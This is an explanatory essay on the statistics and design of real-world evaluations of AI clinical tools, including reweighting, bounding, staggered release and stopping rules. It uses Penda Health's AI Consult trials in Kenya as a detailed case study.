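Local checks need more patients than people tend to expect. If a condition affects 2% of a hospital's patients, the hospital has to run the tool on about 5,000 patients to see 100 cases. If the tool detects 80 of those cases, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 88%.

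Silent running can also reveal timing problems. When AI Consult went live, its responses slowed as more clinics used it at once. Some officers wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so the advice came too late. Penda found this out by watching officers at work, but a silent run at full volume that recorded when each alert appeared would probably have exposed both problems.

A silent trial cannot show what people will do with the output. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the share was about the same whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Many officers were evidently ignoring the alerts or not noticing them.

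Hiding alerts also raises an ethical problem. Penda's safety reports include three cases in the control group in which a hidden red alert might have prevented a lapse. In one, a young adult with chest pain died. Nobody knew at the time whether the alerts were reliable, which is the usual justification for hiding them. But an evaluator can arrange beforehand for a doctor to review the most serious hidden alerts each day, though the trial is then no longer silent for those patients.

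### Reweighting a trial to match its users

An evaluator who knows how a trial's participants differ from the target population can estimate the effect in that population by counting some participants more than others. Each participant gets a weight:

*w* = share of such people in the target population ÷ share of such people in the trial

The estimated effect is the weighted average outcome with the tool minus the weighted average outcome without it:

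effect = (Σ*wY* ÷ Σ*w* in the tool group) − (Σ*wY* ÷ Σ*w* in the control group)

where *Y* is a participant's outcome.

The imaginary mental-health app improves symptoms by 6 points in persistent users and 1 point in casual ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats each person's gain as known. The trial has 80 persistent and 20 casual participants, but after release only 20% of users are persistent. Each persistent participant therefore gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and each casual one gets 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The 80 persistent participants then count as 20 people and the 20 casual ones as 80, so the estimated average gain falls from 5.0 points to 2.0, which is the true average among users after release.

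The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on 20 people. A common measure of the information left is

(Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*² = 100² ÷ (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000 ÷ 325 ≈ 31

The 100 participants provide about as much information as 31 people drawn from the target population, so the margin of error is 1.8 times as wide as it would be with 100 people from that population. A trial with this mix would need 325 participants to make up the difference. A developer who expects mostly casual users would do better to recruit more of them for the trial.

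The method depends on two assumptions. The evaluator must have measured every effect modifier that is more common in one population than in the other, and the trial must have included some people of every kind found in the target population. The first assumption is hard to meet for persistence, because evaluators can't observe it until people start using the app, and can't observe it at all in a control group without the app. They have to use something recorded at the start, such as whether the person gave up on earlier apps, and hope that it predicts persistence equally well with and without a research team's reminders.

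Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply reweighting to studies in which people rate an AI system's answers. Paid online raters tend to be young, for example, while the users of a health chatbot may be older. Guerdan and colleagues warn that weighted estimates become erratic when some kinds of rater rarely complete the task, so they also fit a model that predicts people's ratings. They average its predictions over the target population and add the reweighted average of the model's errors.

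The same procedure works for the app. If a model correctly predicts a gain of 6 points for persistent users but wrongly predicts 2 for casual ones, its average prediction for the target population is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. In the trial, the model's prediction was 1 point too high for each of the 20 casual participants, who each have a weight of 4. The correction is therefore −80 ÷ 100 = −0.8, which brings the estimate back to 2.0. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, there are no errors to reweight, so the estimate is still 2.0. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is right if either the model or the weights are right. If nobody measured an important effect modifier, both will usually be wrong.

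### When a group is missing altogether

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is entirely missing from a trial. If people in an acute crisis make up 10% of users but none of the participants, their weight would be 0.1 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and the trial would have no results from them to weight.

An evaluator can still work out how good or bad the average effect could be. Suppose that no group's average score could plausibly change by more than 10 points in either direction. If users are 20% persistent, 70% casual and 10% in crisis, the first two groups contribute 0.2 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 points. The people in crisis add between −1.0 and +1.0, so the average effect lies between bounds of 0.9 and 2.9. Both bounds are above zero, so the app helps on average, whatever it does to the missing group. If people in crisis made up 30% of users and casual users 50%, the bounds would be −1.3 and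 4.7, and the trial could not show whether the app helped or harmed users on average.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) suggests asking in such cases whether the proposed action is justified throughout the range. With 10% of users in crisis, the average across all users passes this test. For the users in crisis, however, the range is −10 to +10, and the trial doesn't justify offering them the app. The developer should therefore continue to screen them out after release, or study them under close supervision before offering them the app.

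Bounds are often too wide to be useful. An evaluator can instead use a sensitivity analysis to find how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. Without the crisis group, the app's average effect is 1 + 5*p* points, where *p* is the share of persistent users. If the developer can only say that *p* will be between 10% and 40%, the effect will be between 1.5 and 3.0 points. A health service that wants an effect of at least 2 points needs *p* to be at least 20%, and can run a small pilot to check whether it is.

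The same approach works for a characteristic that nobody measured. Suppose the estimated effect after all other corrections is 2.0 points, but critics suspect that the trial attracted more motivated people. If motivated people are 30 percentage points more common in the trial than among users, they would have to gain 6.7 points more than other people for the true effect among users to be zero, since 0.3 × 6.7 ≈ 2.0. Readers can judge whether that is plausible. The calculation does not reveal the true difference, and an evaluator who wants a reassuring answer can choose values that produce one.

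### Randomising the release itself

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, complain that researchers often treat deployment as the end of a project and do not rigorously test whether the deployed system did any good. Companies seldom give a new product to everybody at once, so a release is a good opportunity for a trial. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues points out that studying a staggered release costs little extra, because the company would have staggered it anyway. If the order in which regions or clinics get the tool is random, those still waiting form a control group, and the participants are the real users. The American veterans' hospitals tested polyp detection in much this way.

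In a staggered release, people waiting for the tool may use rival tools. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit what they used. A staggered release also leaves little time to study slow effects, such as loss of skill, because there is no control group once everyone has the tool.

When everyone already has access, researchers can randomise encouragement instead. Suppose a reminder raises the share of patients who use an app from 30% to 50%, and patients who were sent the reminder improve by 0.6 points more on average than those who were not. If the reminder affects symptoms only by getting people to use the app, and puts nobody off, the app's effect on the people it persuaded is

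0.6 ÷ (0.50 − 0.30) = 3.0 points

This is useful to a health service deciding whether to promote the app. It provides no estimate for the 30% who use the app anyway, or for the 50% who ignore it even when reminded. Such a trial also needs about 25 times as many participants as one in which everybody does as assigned, because the reminder changes the behaviour of only one person in five.

A preference design can estimate the effect on people who would choose the tool. Researchers randomly divide participants into three groups: one gets the tool, one does not, and one may choose. Suppose scores improve by 4.0 points in the first group, 2.0 in the second and 3.6 in the third, where 40% choose the tool. The third group differs from the second only because its choosers have the tool, so the effect on choosers is (3.6 − 2.0) ÷ 0.4 = 4.0 points. The third group differs from the first only because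 the other 60% lack the tool, so the effect on those people is (4.0 − 3.6) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.7 points.

An ordinary trial would have reported the average benefit, 2.0 points, which is half the benefit to the people who adopt the tool after release. The calculation assumes that being allowed to choose does not itself make people feel better. It also leaves out anyone who would refuse to join a study that might randomly assign them to go without the tool, a problem METR had.

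### AI Consult: better notes, uncertain benefit

Korom and colleagues' study was already partly a trial inside a deployment. From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. The paper counts 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

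These figures come from the last seven weeks, when Penda was working hard to get officers to use the tool. Colleagues coached them, and managers told each officer how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with others'. That rate fell to 20% of visits, against 40% in the control group. In the first month, before the coaching, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could have been due to chance. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes Penda's efforts as crucial for uptake. OpenAI makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

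The study had little information about patients' health. Penda had follow-up answers from patients for fewer than 40% of visits. A week or so after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients' later choices were also a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

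In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patients' outcomes directly. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, with no extra incentives to use it. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

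| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Screened | 17,626 |
| Met the entry criteria | 10,913 |
| Agreed to take part | 10,591 |
| Enrolled | 9,691 |
| Analysed | 9,347 |

Only 3% of eligible patients declined, so the trial has little of the self-selection that affects trials of apps. The entry criteria excluded far more people, namely patients who needed emergency treatment, could not give consent because of their mental state, could not be phoned, or had come for planned care such as a vaccination. The paper's flow chart gives only the combined total, 6,713, so readers cannot tell how many were emergencies, in which a missed diagnosis does most harm, and how many were routine visits where the tool had little to add. The trial also excluded another 570 patients because their clinical officer had not agreed to take part.

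The officers with the tool wrote better notes, as in the earlier study. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). From these counts alone, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, margin of error 0.55 to 1.08).

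An invented example with two clinics shows how the two results can point in opposite directions.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 72 of 2,400 (3%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 24 of 2,400 (1%) | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 72 of 3,600 (2.0%) | 81 of 3,600 (2.25%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic. The overall failure rate is still higher with the tool, because two thirds of the patients in the tool group come from the clinic where failures are common.

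The real trial had an imbalance of this kind. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group but 8.6% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance would produce it if treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman. A few busy officers with many failures could also have raised the unadjusted rate, since the adjusted analysis gives each of them less influence. Korom and colleagues had balanced the two groups of officers within each clinic, but the trial report does not mention any such balancing.

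The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but there were only 196 failures in all, the direction of the result depends on the adjustment, and the margin of error includes the possibility that the tool had no effect. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

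Each news report used only one of the two results. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the unadjusted figures of 2.2% and 2.0%. Readers would think the tool probably helped if they saw the NPR report, but would find no sign of that in the Birmingham one.

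### Why better notes did not settle the matter

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes very little. In Korom and colleagues' study, the tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.65%. The trial was large enough to detect a fall to 1.0%, a much larger change. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

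The notes may also have improved more than the care did. A doctor who reviews an incomplete note cannot tell whether the officer forgot to examine the patient or only forgot to write it down. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and they could copy its suggestions into the record. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in outcomes that depend less on how well a note is written, such as the correct use of antibiotics for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

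The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The trial tested the tool without Penda's coaching, as most clinics that buy such software would use it.

The control group may have been unusually good as well. The trial began four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended, in the same network, so some officers assigned to work without the tool had probably just used it for 11 weeks. During that study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, because they had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. If the lessons lasted, some of the control group were still benefiting from the tool, and the trial understated its effect.

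Penda was also an unusually well-run place to test the tool. Earlier automatic reminders and other efforts to improve quality had raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A clinic with more mistakes to correct could gain more if it has electronic records and staff who fill them in during the visit.

### Monitoring and stopping rules

After release, an evaluator can compare actual results with the trial's predictions. Harm to a small group may not show up in an average, so the developer has to record who belongs to the groups that the trial excluded or barely included, and monitor those groups.

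Monitoring also needs a rule, written before release, for when to switch the tool off. Once a product has customers, a pause is expensive and people find reasons to wait for more data. Suppose a network of clinics expects 5 treatment failures a month in some group of patients, and agrees to stop using the tool for that group if there are 11 or more in a month. If the failure rate hasn't changed, there is still about a 1.4% chance each month of reaching 11. The chance of reaching it in the first month is 88% if the rate has tripled, but only 42% if it has doubled. With 20 such groups, there is a 24% chance of at least one false alarm each month. A sensible rule might therefore have two thresholds, a lower one for reviewing cases and a higher one for stopping use.

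An independent board reviewed safety in the AI Consult trial, starting after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend suspending the trial. The trial had no formal rule for stopping early because of benefit. Reviewers linked none of the 6 deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

Automatic measures can mislead. Penda can track every day, for every officer, how many visits end with an unresolved red alert. But an officer whose managers watch this number can also clear an alert just by rewording the note. Korom and colleagues had both doctors and two language models judge visits, and the models found larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the doctors did (13%). One possible reason, which the researchers raise, is that officers had learned from AI Consult to write notes that language models rate well.

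### Reporting standards and regulators

Reporting rules can make a trial's limits visible, though they cannot improve its sample. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for reporting trials, added 14 items for AI, including the software version and how people interacted with it. The AI Consult trial followed CONSORT-AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further, with 33 guidelines and a template for claims. Under the template, a claim should specify the people, the task, the kind of access to AI, the effect and its margin of error, the comparison, the period, and where more evidence is needed.

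For AI Consult, such a claim might read: "At 16 private, mainly urban clinics in Kenya from April to July 2025, giving clinical officers AI Consult with GPT-4o multiplied the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by an estimated 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), compared with the same record system without it. The patients had mostly acute complaints. Use in rural or public clinics, or with another model, needs more evidence." This wording makes clear that the claim is not about AI in medicine generally. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves studies.

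Regulators increasingly ask about performance in the intended setting, though not always with legal force. Mukundan and colleagues describe the approaches in the European Union and the United States. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, including testing, data suited to the context of use, human oversight and accuracy. In voluntary guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises developers to demonstrate validity, including external validity, before deployment, and to respond when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

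Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to state in advance what will happen if the evidence for a claim fails: a narrower use, more evidence, withdrawal, or a review of the decisions already made. By their reasoning, Google's early tests of its eye-disease software supported only the claim that it can detect retinopathy in photographs, and using it to guide referrals in a particular clinic needed separate proof.

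### When the model changes before the results arrive

The last patient joined the AI Consult trial in July 2025, and the results appeared in the summer of 2026, when GPT-4o was long out of date. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for one moment. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said reviewers ask why a team did not test a newer model, as if it could rerun the study like a computer benchmark. Another found that the same model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could prevent such changes during a study by keeping a fixed version available until it ends.

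Some parts of a trial's result stay valid longer than others. The benefit of a tool like AI Consult depends on how often its alerts are right, how often clinicians act on them, and how often acting prevents harm. A new model mainly changes how often the alerts are right, which an evaluator can measure in days by running the model on stored visits. Clinicians' responses also need to be measured again, because people may trust a better model more, but evaluators can do this within weeks using logs from a staggered release. How often a treatment error harms a patient depends on the illnesses and the clinic, and hardly at all on the model, so it is worth measuring once in a very large trial.

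Penda could run such a trial as part of its ordinary work. The software costs 4 cents a patient, so using it for half of 139,000 people would cost about $2,800. In Korom and colleagues' study, 46% of visits were eligible and had the patient's consent. At that rate, Penda would have about 185,000 such visits a year, enough to reach 139,000 in nine months. But Penda's routine calls got an answer for fewer than 40% of visits. With that response rate, the trial would take about two years, unless Penda paid for more persistent follow-up.

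Penda would probably change the model several times in two years. The comparison would stay fair if every officer with the tool got each update at the same time, but the trial would then measure the effect of giving officers the current version, rather than the effect of any single version. That result is probably more useful to a clinic deciding whether to subscribe.

Whether to use a tool in the meantime depends on what could go wrong. Agweyu and colleagues' results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Given that range, it is reasonable for Penda to keep using a cheap tool whose advice a trained clinician can reject, while collecting better data. A chatbot that talks to suicidal people without human supervision would need much stronger evidence before release, even if gathering it took so long that the model was out of date.
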